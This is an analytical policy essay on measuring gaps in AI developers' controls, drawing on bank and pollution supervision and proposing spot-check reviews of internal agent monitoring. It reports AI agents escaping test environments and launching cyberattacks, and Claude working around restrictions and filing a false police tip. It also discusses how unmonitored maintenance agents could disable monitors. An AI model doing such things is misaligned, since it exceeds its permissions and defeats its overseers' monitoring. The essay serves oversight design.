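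The increases varied widely around the average. Reading the files raised the total of bad loans by 27% in shipping but by only 5% in home loans. The two steps together raised the total by between 7% and 116%, depending on the borrowers' country, so a ranking of countries by reported bad loans could have been badly wrong. The ECB also applied stricter criteria than accounting rules required, so many of the corrections didn't mean that a bank had broken those rules.

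The second step added almost no bad loans in ordinary consumer lending and retail lending to small businesses. Reviewers did not read the files for these loans, so the result doesn't show that the banks had classified them correctly. Across the types of lending they did examine, bad loans rose by about 12% in the second step. AI reviews can mislead in the same way if readers assume a control works because no failures were recorded, when nobody inspected it.

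The ECB's review covered all 130 banks, so it can't show what would have happened without an inspection. Banks might have reclassified some of the loans anyway as the economy changed. Passalacqua, Angelini, Lotti and colleagues (2021), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, dealt with this problem by studying on-site inspections by the Bank of Italy, whose choice of banks was close to random. They used records of individual loans to firms to compare inspected banks with similar uninspected ones.

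The inspected banks later reclassified more loans as bad. Because the banks were chosen almost at random, the inspections probably caused this, rather than some earlier weakness at those banks. Once their records were accurate, the banks also cut lending to weak firms and lent more to productive ones.

All these banks had accountants, external auditors and a long-established duty to report bad loans. Firms answering questions about AI often have no equivalents for their AI systems, so their answers may well be less accurate than the banks' were.

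### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Regulators with few inspectors often require firms to hire an outside auditor. In Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to submit an environmental audit each year, but they chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the customer. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

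The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One kept the existing system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Engineers repeated measurements in the first group too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions.

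Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine dust and soot, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which is implausible if they were measuring honestly. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, mainly the ones that had polluted most.

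The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. If they had changed only the payment, an auditor who wanted to be hired again would still have had a reason to please the factory.

Employers in New York choose and pay the auditors who test their hiring tools, much as the Gujarat factories did. The Gujarat results are a reason to pay more attention to the Comptroller's doubts about some auditors' independence, although they don't prove that the bias audits are false. The city could assign auditors at random and charge employers a standard fee. The ICO can now require expert reports, which raise a similar concern because the organisation under examination commissions and pays for them.

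### Three reasons for a wrong answer

An organisation may give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, reads the question generously, or conceals the truth, and each cause needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Remedies that fit | Remedy that does little |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | System logs, payment records, interviews with staff who use the tools | Heavier penalties for false answers |
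| Reading generously | Precise definitions, document requests, demonstrations | Asking the same question again |
| Concealing | Unannounced spot checks, private staff interviews, auditors assigned at random | Documents that the firm selects |

Organisations often don't know the answers, as with the Australian firm whose central register was incomplete and the American hospitals that answered "don't know" when asked about evaluating their models. Threatening such organisations with penalties may make them search harder, but it doesn't tell them where to look. An inspector could compare the register with payments to AI suppliers and with network logs, which record when staff computers connect to AI services. Interviews with the people who do the work can reveal tools that appear in neither the payments nor the logs, such as an AI feature added in an update to ordinary office software.

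Firms interpret questions in their own favour when the wording allows it, as some Australian firms did with "human in the loop" and some British employers seem to have done with the rules on automated decisions. A regulator can narrow the question by asking for something that only a working control produces. A firm that discusses a model once a year might answer yes to "Do you monitor this model?", but it would have nothing to send if the regulator asked for the last three alerts and a record of what staff did about each.

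Concealment is harder to deal with because the firm can plan for the inspection. It may prepare a good demonstration or hand over only the documents that support its answer. Inspectors can reduce this risk by arriving without notice, taking logs directly from the system, and talking to staff without their managers present. Document requests still have some value, particularly for papers staff wrote before the regulator showed any interest. ASIC learned of the unmonitored credit model from such a paper.

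The pattern of errors can help identify the cause. Careless mistakes tend to go in both directions, as they did in the American inventories, where agencies listed hundreds of items they should have left out. Generous readings and concealment usually make the organisation look better. If more precise wording changes the answer, as it did when ASIC asked specifically about bias, the original wording was probably part of the problem.

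Results that cluster just within a limit are a warning sign. New York employers publish their tools' selection ratios, which many auditors judge by the four-fifths (80%) rule. If many published ratios were 81% or 82% and hardly any were 78% or 79%, an inspector would have reason to check the underlying data. The pattern could also be innocent, because employers may have adjusted their tools until they passed or stopped using ones that failed.

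Spot checks need not be large. The hypothetical lender, for example, has 40 AI systems and reports that it monitors 26. An inspector picks ten of the 26 at random and asks to see the monitoring at work. It works for eight, but nobody ever switched it on for the other two. If the same proportion holds for all 26, about five of the lender's claims are false, and the coverage gap is about 48% instead of the reported 35%.

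That estimate is rough, but even fewer checks would probably reveal that something was wrong. If five of the 26 claims are false, checking five systems at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one false claim, and checking ten has a 93% chance. These checks can't find systems missing from the lender's list, so the inspector would also have to search payments and logs.

### Where the analogy with loans and pollution fails

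Inspectors could recheck the banks and factories because they had clear tests to apply. They could check whether a loan was 90 days overdue, or measure the dust in a chimney with an instrument. "Adequate monitoring" of an AI system has no comparable definition. One inspector might accept a weekly report on a credit model's accuracy, while another might insist on daily alerts and separate results for different groups of customers. If a firm reports that its monitoring is adequate and an inspector disagrees, the firm may have answered falsely, or the two may have different standards.

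The audits of AI in New York, Washington and The Hague largely avoided this problem by checking fairly clear requirements, such as whether an employer had posted its bias audit, an agency had filled in a form or a ministry had registered a system. They found many errors in the paperwork, but they can't show how often organisations wrongly say that a control works, which is what a regulator most needs to know when half of a survey's respondents report monitoring.

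Regulators can define parts of the question as precisely as they define a bad loan. For example, they could define monitoring as an automatic check of a model's output at least once a week, with a named person who receives the alerts and a record of each response. This would be too strict for software that sorts the post and too lenient for an agent that makes payments, so the definition would need to vary with the level of risk. Even the ECB, which had a draft that European regulators had already published, had to impose a common definition of a bad loan before it could compare banks.

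To test whether a definition is clear enough, two inspectors could separately examine the same 30 AI systems and decide whether each had adequate monitoring. If they agreed on 28, the regulator could reasonably treat a conflict between a firm's answer and an inspection as the firm's error. If they agreed on only 18, the definition would need more work, because two people tossing coins would agree on about 15.

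A bank also eventually finds out whether it classified a loan correctly, because the borrower either repays or defaults. An AI monitoring system, however, might run for years without meeting the fault it is supposed to catch, and nobody would know whether it could catch it. Inspectors could test this without waiting for a real fault by feeding deliberately corrupted applications to a copy of a credit model and timing how long an alert takes to reach someone who acts on it.

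## Information now collected from frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now give information about their controls to the OECD, to American, European and South Korean authorities, and to several outside evaluators. Most of what they tell governments stays confidential, and the developers write much of the public information themselves. None of this information yet measures the coverage gap at any frontier developer.

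A bank generally starts using an AI system at launch, but a frontier developer may use a new model internally for some time, to write code and do research, before selling access to it. The developer's control delay therefore starts with that internal use, and information about released models alone doesn't cover the first part of the delay.

### Voluntary reports to the OECD

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD runs a questionnaire based on the code's 11 actions, which it opened in February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The questionnaire is voluntary and open to any organisation.

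The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it, without reviewing or verifying it. It published 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026 up to 30 November. Few came from frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years and Google was among the first to take part, but Meta and xAI have not reported. The other respondents include the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, so a percentage across all the reports would be almost useless for describing frontier developers.

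The first analysis, the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered 20 organisations. The OECD (2025) noted in a summary that larger technology firms tended to report more advanced practices. These firms may well have better controls, but they also have more staff to write about those controls.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire, with a simpler structure and new questions on AI agents. The OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it and encouraged them to report by 1 September. About 20 of them had a report on the public list by the end of November. Mistral, the French developer, had pledged but had not yet reported.

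The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* combines tick-boxes with written answers. One question is about the security measures an organisation uses when it tests AI systems, and the options include "isolated and secure test environments", limits on internet access, and audit logs. An organisation can truthfully tick a box for a measure it rarely uses, or tick it in good faith without knowing that its test environment is not fully isolated. This is a concern because, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported that AI agents escaped their test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

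The written questions are better. The OECD asks who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence and approvals that decision requires, which safeguards must be in place first, and how the organisation uses incident reports to correct problems. Specific answers would give an inspector something to check. But in its 2025 report, Anthropic answered several questions by referring readers to its Transparency Hub, where it already described its practices.

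### The FTC's orders and subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can use Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to compel companies to answer questions for wide-ranging studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. In September 2025 it used this power to send orders about companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend, to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Meta owns Instagram, so the seven orders went to six corporate groups, which did not include Anthropic.

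The FTC (2025) asked how the companies measure, test and monitor negative effects before and after they launch a chatbot, and how they enforce their own rules, such as age limits. It also demanded data, including revenue by users' age group and the frequency and length of chat sessions, according to PPC Land.

The study is compulsory, like the American states' questionnaires to insurers, but it is slow. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that such studies usually take about five years, but that he expected to publish this one "sometime next year". That would be 16 to 27 months after the orders. Ferguson said the FTC had kept the number of companies small because he didn't want to describe an industry that had changed since the study began. He also said the companies were cooperating and data was already arriving.

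The orders concern companion chatbots, particularly their effects on children, so the answers won't show how OpenAI or xAI controls the agents its own engineers use.

The FTC's other inquiry comes closer to that. In the summer of 2026 the agency began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, and it confirmed the investigation on 30 September. Two weeks later a spokesperson confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (Cunningham, 2026). The FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October it demanded that Anthropic executives testify, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi,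 2026).

Internal documents and sworn testimony can reveal much that a questionnaire would miss, as ASIC found with one firm's internal report. But the FTC is looking for violations of consumer law, so it has no particular reason to count properly controlled systems. The agency has declined to comment further, and the public may see the documents only if there is a lawsuit or settlement.

### California's reports on incidents and internal use

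California enacted SB 53, a law on frontier developers, on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. The law combines public documents with confidential reports to the state. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* summarises the main duties, the heaviest of which apply only to large developers:

| What the developer must produce | When | Who sees it |
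|---|---|---|
| A framework setting out its risk thresholds, safeguards and internal governance | Yearly review, with changes published within 30 days | The public |
| A transparency report on a new frontier model | With each new model | The public |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| A report on a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services |

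The law also forbids developers to lie about catastrophic risks from their models, how they manage those risks, or whether they comply with their own framework. A developer that ignores its published framework therefore takes a legal risk if it claims to follow it. This gives the public documents more weight than the reports to the OECD. However, a framework is still a policy, and the public version may be too general for outsiders to tell whether staff follow it.

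The summaries on internal use are the most relevant to governance lag because they cover the period before release. But according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley, the developer summarises its own assessment, so the office learns the company's conclusions and perhaps little about how it reached them. SB 53 does not set up an inspection programme to test the summaries, and an emergency services office would probably need outside help to question them.

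Not every accident has to be reported. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what counts as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised tampering with a model that causes serious harm
- a catastrophic risk that materialises
- loss of control of a model that results in injury or major property damage
- a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards

If an agent filled in the wrong form on someone's website, the error would probably not qualify as a reportable incident, even if it showed that the developer had no working monitor on that agent. Regulators who want to measure governance lag also need reports of minor failures, because these are more frequent and reveal the same missing controls.

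The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual summary. There are so few large frontier developers that readers may easily guess which companies an informative summary describes.

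### What the European Union can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the widest formal powers. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information, and can evaluate the model if these are not enough. It can appoint independent experts for an evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by restricting a model's access to the European market or fining its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

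An evaluation under these powers would be the nearest equivalent to the ECB's examination of loan files. For now, the public record consists of press reports about the Commission's questions to developers. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments. On 4 December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

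Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the Commission could examine the model that customers use but perhaps not the conditions of the company's tests, during which the agents escaped. California's lawmakers avoided part of this problem by explicitly naming internal use. The European dispute is about the law's scope, so a better questionnaire won't resolve it.

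### South Korea's checks on language models

In March 2024, two years before the European Commission's enforcement powers began, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced the results of checks on OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and two Korean companies, Naver and Wrtn. It was concerned that training data from the internet could include identifiers such as resident registration numbers, and that companies did not tell users clearly enough that people might read their conversations. It recommended improvements.

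The commission later examined the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025. That April, the commission said DeepSeek had transferred users' data, including what they had typed into the chatbot, to companies abroad without their consent.

Like the ICO's auditors, the Korean officials traced personal data, so they could find an undisclosed transfer that a company might never have mentioned in a voluntary report. This approach is much less useful for checking whether an AI agent stays inside its test environment, because that may involve no personal data. The 2024 checks do show that one regulator can ask American and domestic developers similar questions and publish the findings together, which no financial or health regulator has done with frontier developers.

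### Scores from outside groups

Outside groups can't compel AI developers to answer their questions, but they can publish low scores for those that don't. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered public documents and emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

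It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and the results were public by 7 July, when Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported them. The observation delay of about five weeks is shorter than that of any regulator's review with a published date. The table adds the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and shows which developers have answered other requests.

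| Developer | Score, Dec 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 index survey | Reported to the OECD, 2025 or 2026 | Received an FTC chatbot order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes | Yes (Google) | Yes (Alphabet) |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes | No | No |
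| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | No | No | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No | No | No |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | No | No | No |

Five of the nine companies answered the survey. They scored 1.83 on average, and the other four averaged 0.58. Companies with weak controls may avoid questions, which would produce such a gap, but the scoring method also creates part of it. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the experts have less evidence to credit when a company discloses little. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

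DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral answered neither voluntary request and received no FTC order. Of the three, only the order applied to xAI. Anyone who relied on voluntary answers would therefore know least about the four lowest-scoring companies.

Small changes in the scores mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03. If four experts graded each of the six areas, one expert lowering one grade by one step (0.3) would reduce the overall score by 0.3 ÷ (4 × 6), or about 0.013. Two or three such decisions would account for OpenAI's fall. A new expert had also joined the panel, and the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed. xAI's drop of 0.52 is too large to explain this way, although the company also stopped answering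 the survey.

The scores also partly reflect the institute's own views. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. A company could control its present systems well and still disagree with that statement. The indicators within each area have no fixed weights, so readers can't remove this one and recalculate the scores.

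The survey answers are more useful than the grades for measuring governance lag. The institute asked five companies how far they had put their safety frameworks into practice. All but Z.ai had published a framework, but only Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its own. Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. So by the companies' own accounts, written policies were ahead of working controls at three of the four. The 2026 British survey of financial firms found the same pattern. However, the developers' answers depend on their candour, because a company that interprets "fully implemented" strictly will look worse than one that doesn't.

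The institute also asked whether outside safety tests came before or after a company gave many of its own teams access to a model. One company answered "before" and another "after". The answers don't include dates, but "after" means there was some control delay for outside testing. Regulators have rarely asked financial firms such a direct question. The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after".

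All of these are self-reports. The institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies only on how much they disclose about their models. Its 100 indicators cover topics including the training data, the computing power used and the effects after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the 18-point fall doesn't reliably show how much disclosure changed at the same companies.

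The index also measures transparency rather than control. A developer could earn a point for disclosing that it doesn't monitor a certain use of its model, while a competitor would earn nothing for excellent monitoring that it kept secret. The index is a good guide to where outsiders lack information, and it found companies especially opaque about how people use their models after release.

### Assessors inside the companies

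OpenAI said in its response to the Future of Life Institute's survey that it monitored "all standard internal coding agent deployments". An outside test later found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI has since widened it. The finding may not contradict the survey response, because "standard" leaves room for exceptions. But an outsider needed access to find out how much the exceptions mattered, because the survey did not show it.

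Until recently, outside evaluators usually had such access only for short periods before a model's release. Two companies in the survey chose "more than two weeks" as the longest continuous access they had given, although the survey offered longer options. The companies also had considerable control over publication. OpenAI said that results from before release were confidential and evaluators needed its approval to publish them, but that they could publish independently about tests they ran on the released model. Google DeepMind said it published its own summaries and had the final say over their content. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a report after OpenAI reviewed it, and noted that it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response.

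In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company. On 15 October Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

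Even a narrow redaction can prevent readers from measuring a lag. Suppose an assessor finds that 300 of a company's 2,000 internal agents have no live monitoring, a coverage gap of 15%. If the company removes the total because it reveals the scale of its research, readers won't know whether the 300 unmonitored agents are 2% or 50% of all its agents. The assessor could avoid this by publishing the percentage and withholding both counts. Delaying publication does less damage, provided the assessor also publishes the date the figures describe.

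The agreed scope of the assessments at OpenAI may matter more than the redactions. An assessor's report can be accurate and still omit a team or type of agent outside the assessor's remit. The four organisations might together cover the company well if someone compares their scopes, but they might also all examine the same well-run part.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. METR's access is similar, but a bank examiner's authority comes from law, and the bank can't choose a different examiner. Anthropic selected METR and decides what access to offer, and its competitors need not offer any.

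The White House has announced a broader but less defined set of voluntary commitments, which come from an accord that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. On 3 December it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

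The companies have to hire auditors a month before anyone has settled the standards. An auditor can use January to learn how the company works, but a contract signed in December may not cover what the standards require. If the standards require only a documented monitoring policy, the audits will show less than METR's staff could learn in a week. The companies will also hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did.

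### Detection time after an incident

Incident disclosures can show how slowly a developer notices that something has gone wrong. The useful measure is the detection time:

detection time = date the developer discovers the incident − date the incident happens

Detection time differs from the control delay because a monitor might have been running since launch and still take weeks to reveal a problem if nobody reads its alerts or it doesn't cover the relevant action. A long detection time is evidence that monitoring was missing, incomplete or ignored, and a company's policy documents are unlikely to show which.

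On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The two months include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. An outsider needs to know when Anthropic did each to judge whether to blame the monitoring or the decision to wait.

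Small incidents like this one can also be informative. A company with a large safety staff took up to two months to find a false tip to the police, even though the tip was a visible action on someone else's computer. An agent's mistake in an internal research file might go unnoticed for longer.

California's 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it would not necessarily speed up detection. If a serious incident happens on 1 July and the developer discovers it on 1 September, the developer can report it as late as 16 September, 77 days after the incident, and still comply. Counsel Stack's list of what the law requires in a report includes the date of the incident and whether it involved internal use, but not the date of discovery. The Office of Emergency Services could still estimate the detection time. If a developer meets the deadline and its report arrives 77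 days after the incident, detection took between 62 and 77 days.

Averages of these times could mislead, because they leave out incidents that nobody has discovered. A developer that finds ten incidents within a day and misses 30 others would have an average detection time of a day or less. Another that searches its old logs and finds all 40 would report more incidents and a longer average, although it knows more about its own systems. Anthropic's disclosures therefore don't show that it controls its models worse than a competitor that has disclosed nothing.

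## How a thematic review of frontier developers could work

A thematic review could measure one control the same way at every frontier developer. Existing reports, government orders and embedded assessors don't do this, because they cover different companies and different questions. Researchers' proposals for supervising and auditing these developers cover the powers a reviewer would need, the information to request and how to test it, but a regulator would still have to decide exactly what to count.

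### Who would collect what

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes giving the job to government supervisors, who have access to a company's private information and discretion over how to respond to it. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would first receive regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff at any level to learn how the developer uses its own AI before release. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a launch, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

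Supervisors might use this discretion arbitrarily, or defer too much to the companies. In a longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore accepts supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. Wills argues that supervision of frontier developers meets all three conditions.

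Bennett builds on this in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay calling for permanent teams that each follow one developer. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had 15 to 20 staff assigned only to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier. Teams of the same size for six developers would need 90 to 120 people, which is a small staff for a government, though the field has few specialists to draw on. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues (2024) suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. Bennett expects this to be mostly unnecessary, because supervisors could do most of the work remotely.

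Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, set out in more detail what developers should report. Developers would share details of development, such as current and upcoming training runs, only with government. They would also share reports on risks, harms and safeguards with independent experts, and with other developers that submit their own reports. These reports would include near misses, monitoring procedures, and cases where internal procedures failed or the company never adopted them. Those cases are direct evidence of a governance lag. But developers would still be reporting on themselves, so Kolt and colleagues suggest legal sanctions for misreporting and independent auditors to help detect it.

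*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the main role to private auditors. They would examine a developer's whole company, including AI it uses only internally, and rate how much confidence their conclusions deserve on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs).

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What auditors could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
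| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, and the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal records, samples of logs, staff interviews, repeats of the company's tests | Problems outside the sample, hidden systems | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
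| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. An AAL-1 audit would be of little use for measuring controls on internal agents, because the auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value and learn little about systems other than the one they test. A review of internal monitoring therefore needs roughly AAL-2.

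### An illustrative review of agent monitoring

The design below is an illustration, not any regulator's plan. It covers a single control, the monitoring of AI agents that a developer uses internally. A public supervisor with the power to compel answers would run the review. The supervisor would choose and pay the auditors who carry out the technical tests, so the auditors would not depend on the developers for work.

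**Population.** The review would cover every company that had built, within the past year, an AI system no more than three months behind the state of the art. Brundage and colleagues offer this as one possible definition of the most advanced developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Focusing on developers suits this review because a company's internal agents may run on a model it never sells. So few companies would qualify that the review would not need to sample them.

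The review would measure agents' work in agent-hours, each equal to one agent working for one hour. A count of agents would mean little, because a company can start a thousand of them in a minute and stop them just as quickly. Inspectors can also compare agent-hours with the company's records of computing use. Agent-hours are adequate for calculating what share of the work is monitored, but they are a poor measure of how much work agents do over several years, because faster chips let an agent do more in an hour.

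An agent-hour would count as monitored if a record of the agent's actions went to a system the agent could not alter, that system checked the record within ten minutes, and any alert reached a named person. Without a fixed time limit, one developer could count a weekly review as monitoring while another counted only live checks. Ten minutes is arbitrary, and would be too long for an agent that can delete a database.

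**Evidence requested.** Each developer would supply:

- a list of every setting in which agents can run, including training runs and safety tests, with the permissions they have there
- the date it first used each model internally, and the date monitoring began for each kind of activity
- its computing records for the quarter
- the last 50 alerts for each kind of activity, and what staff did about them
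- every known incident, with the date it happened, the date staff discovered it and how they found it

**Spot checks.** For each kind of activity, inspectors would draw 60 agent-hours at random from the computing records and look for them in the monitor's records. They would sample from the computing records because the monitor's own records can't include anything it missed. If 5% of an activity's agent-hours were unmonitored, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would also stage harmless breaches, such as telling an agent to open a file marked off limits, and time how long it took someone to respond. They would interview engineers privately about agents missing from the list.

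**Frequency.** Developers would report figures every quarter, and inspectors would fully examine each developer once a year. A developer's first internal use of a new model, or a serious incident, would trigger an extra check within 30 days. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mix of periodic examinations, reviews after major changes and automated monitoring.

The supervisor would publish results for each developer by name six weeks after each quarter ends. It would give percentages and delays for each kind of activity but withhold the number of agent-hours, because that could reveal the scale of a company's research. If a figure would help attackers find a weakness, the supervisor could withhold it for up to 90 days but would have to disclose that it had done so.

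### Three measures and an invented developer

The review would produce three measures. The share monitored is the opposite of the coverage gap:

share monitored = monitored agent-hours ÷ all agent-hours

The time to full monitoring is a control delay that starts with internal use instead of release:

time to full monitoring = date monitoring covers at least 95% of agent-hours in every kind of activity − date of first internal use

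The remaining measure is the detection time for incidents.

Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally on 1 March and reports on its agents for April to June. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of activity | Agent-hours | Share monitored | Days from first internal use to monitoring | Planted breaches detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 650,000 | 99% | 0 | 5 of 5 |
| Research experiments | 200,000 | 98% | 14 | 5 of 5 |
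| Office work | 80,000 | 99% | 21 | 5 of 5 |
| Safety tests | 50,000 | 98% | 7 | 4 of 5 |
| Maintaining training and monitoring systems | 20,000 | 0% | At least 121 | 0 of 5 |
| All activity | 1,000,000 | 96.8% | At least 121 | 19 of 25 |

The developer could truthfully announce that it monitors 97% of its agents' work, even though it monitors none of the work of the agents that maintain its training and monitoring systems. These agents account for only 2% of the hours, but they may be the most dangerous in the company because they could change how it trains its next model. They could also switch off the monitor that covers everything else, so the high percentages for the other activities depend on these agents leaving it on.

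The average could improve while this problem remained. If agents wrote twice as much code in the next quarter and nothing else changed, the share monitored would rise to 97.6%. A company-wide target of 95% would give the developer no reason to fix the gap. A sample of 60 agent-hours drawn from all the company's activity would also have about a 30% chance of including no maintenance work.

An average delay can mislead in the same way. The hours-weighted average for the four monitored activities was about five days. But the time to full monitoring is at least 121 days, because the developer still had no monitoring for maintenance on 30 June.

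Suppose the developer also discovered 12 incidents. It found 11 within a day, and an engineer happened to notice the other, in the maintenance work, after 62 days. The median detection time is one day and the mean is about six. The supervisor should also publish the longest time and how staff found each incident, since a chance discovery is not evidence of a working monitor. Planted breaches give some idea of how many incidents go undiscovered, because the inspectors know how many they planted and can count the six that the developer missed.

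### What changes from banking

Bank regulators often publish anonymous results, but this works badly with a handful of companies. Suppose five developers monitor 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 40% of their agents' work. The average of 86% makes the group look mediocre and hides the one company with a serious problem. But if the other four publish their own figures, anyone can use the average to work out the fifth. Naming every company is more informative, and it is fairer than letting competitors decide whether to expose the weak developer.

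A review must also start earlier in an AI system's life. Bennett points out that developers concentrate safety evaluations around model releases, but the most serious future risks are likely to come from using advanced models internally for AI research.

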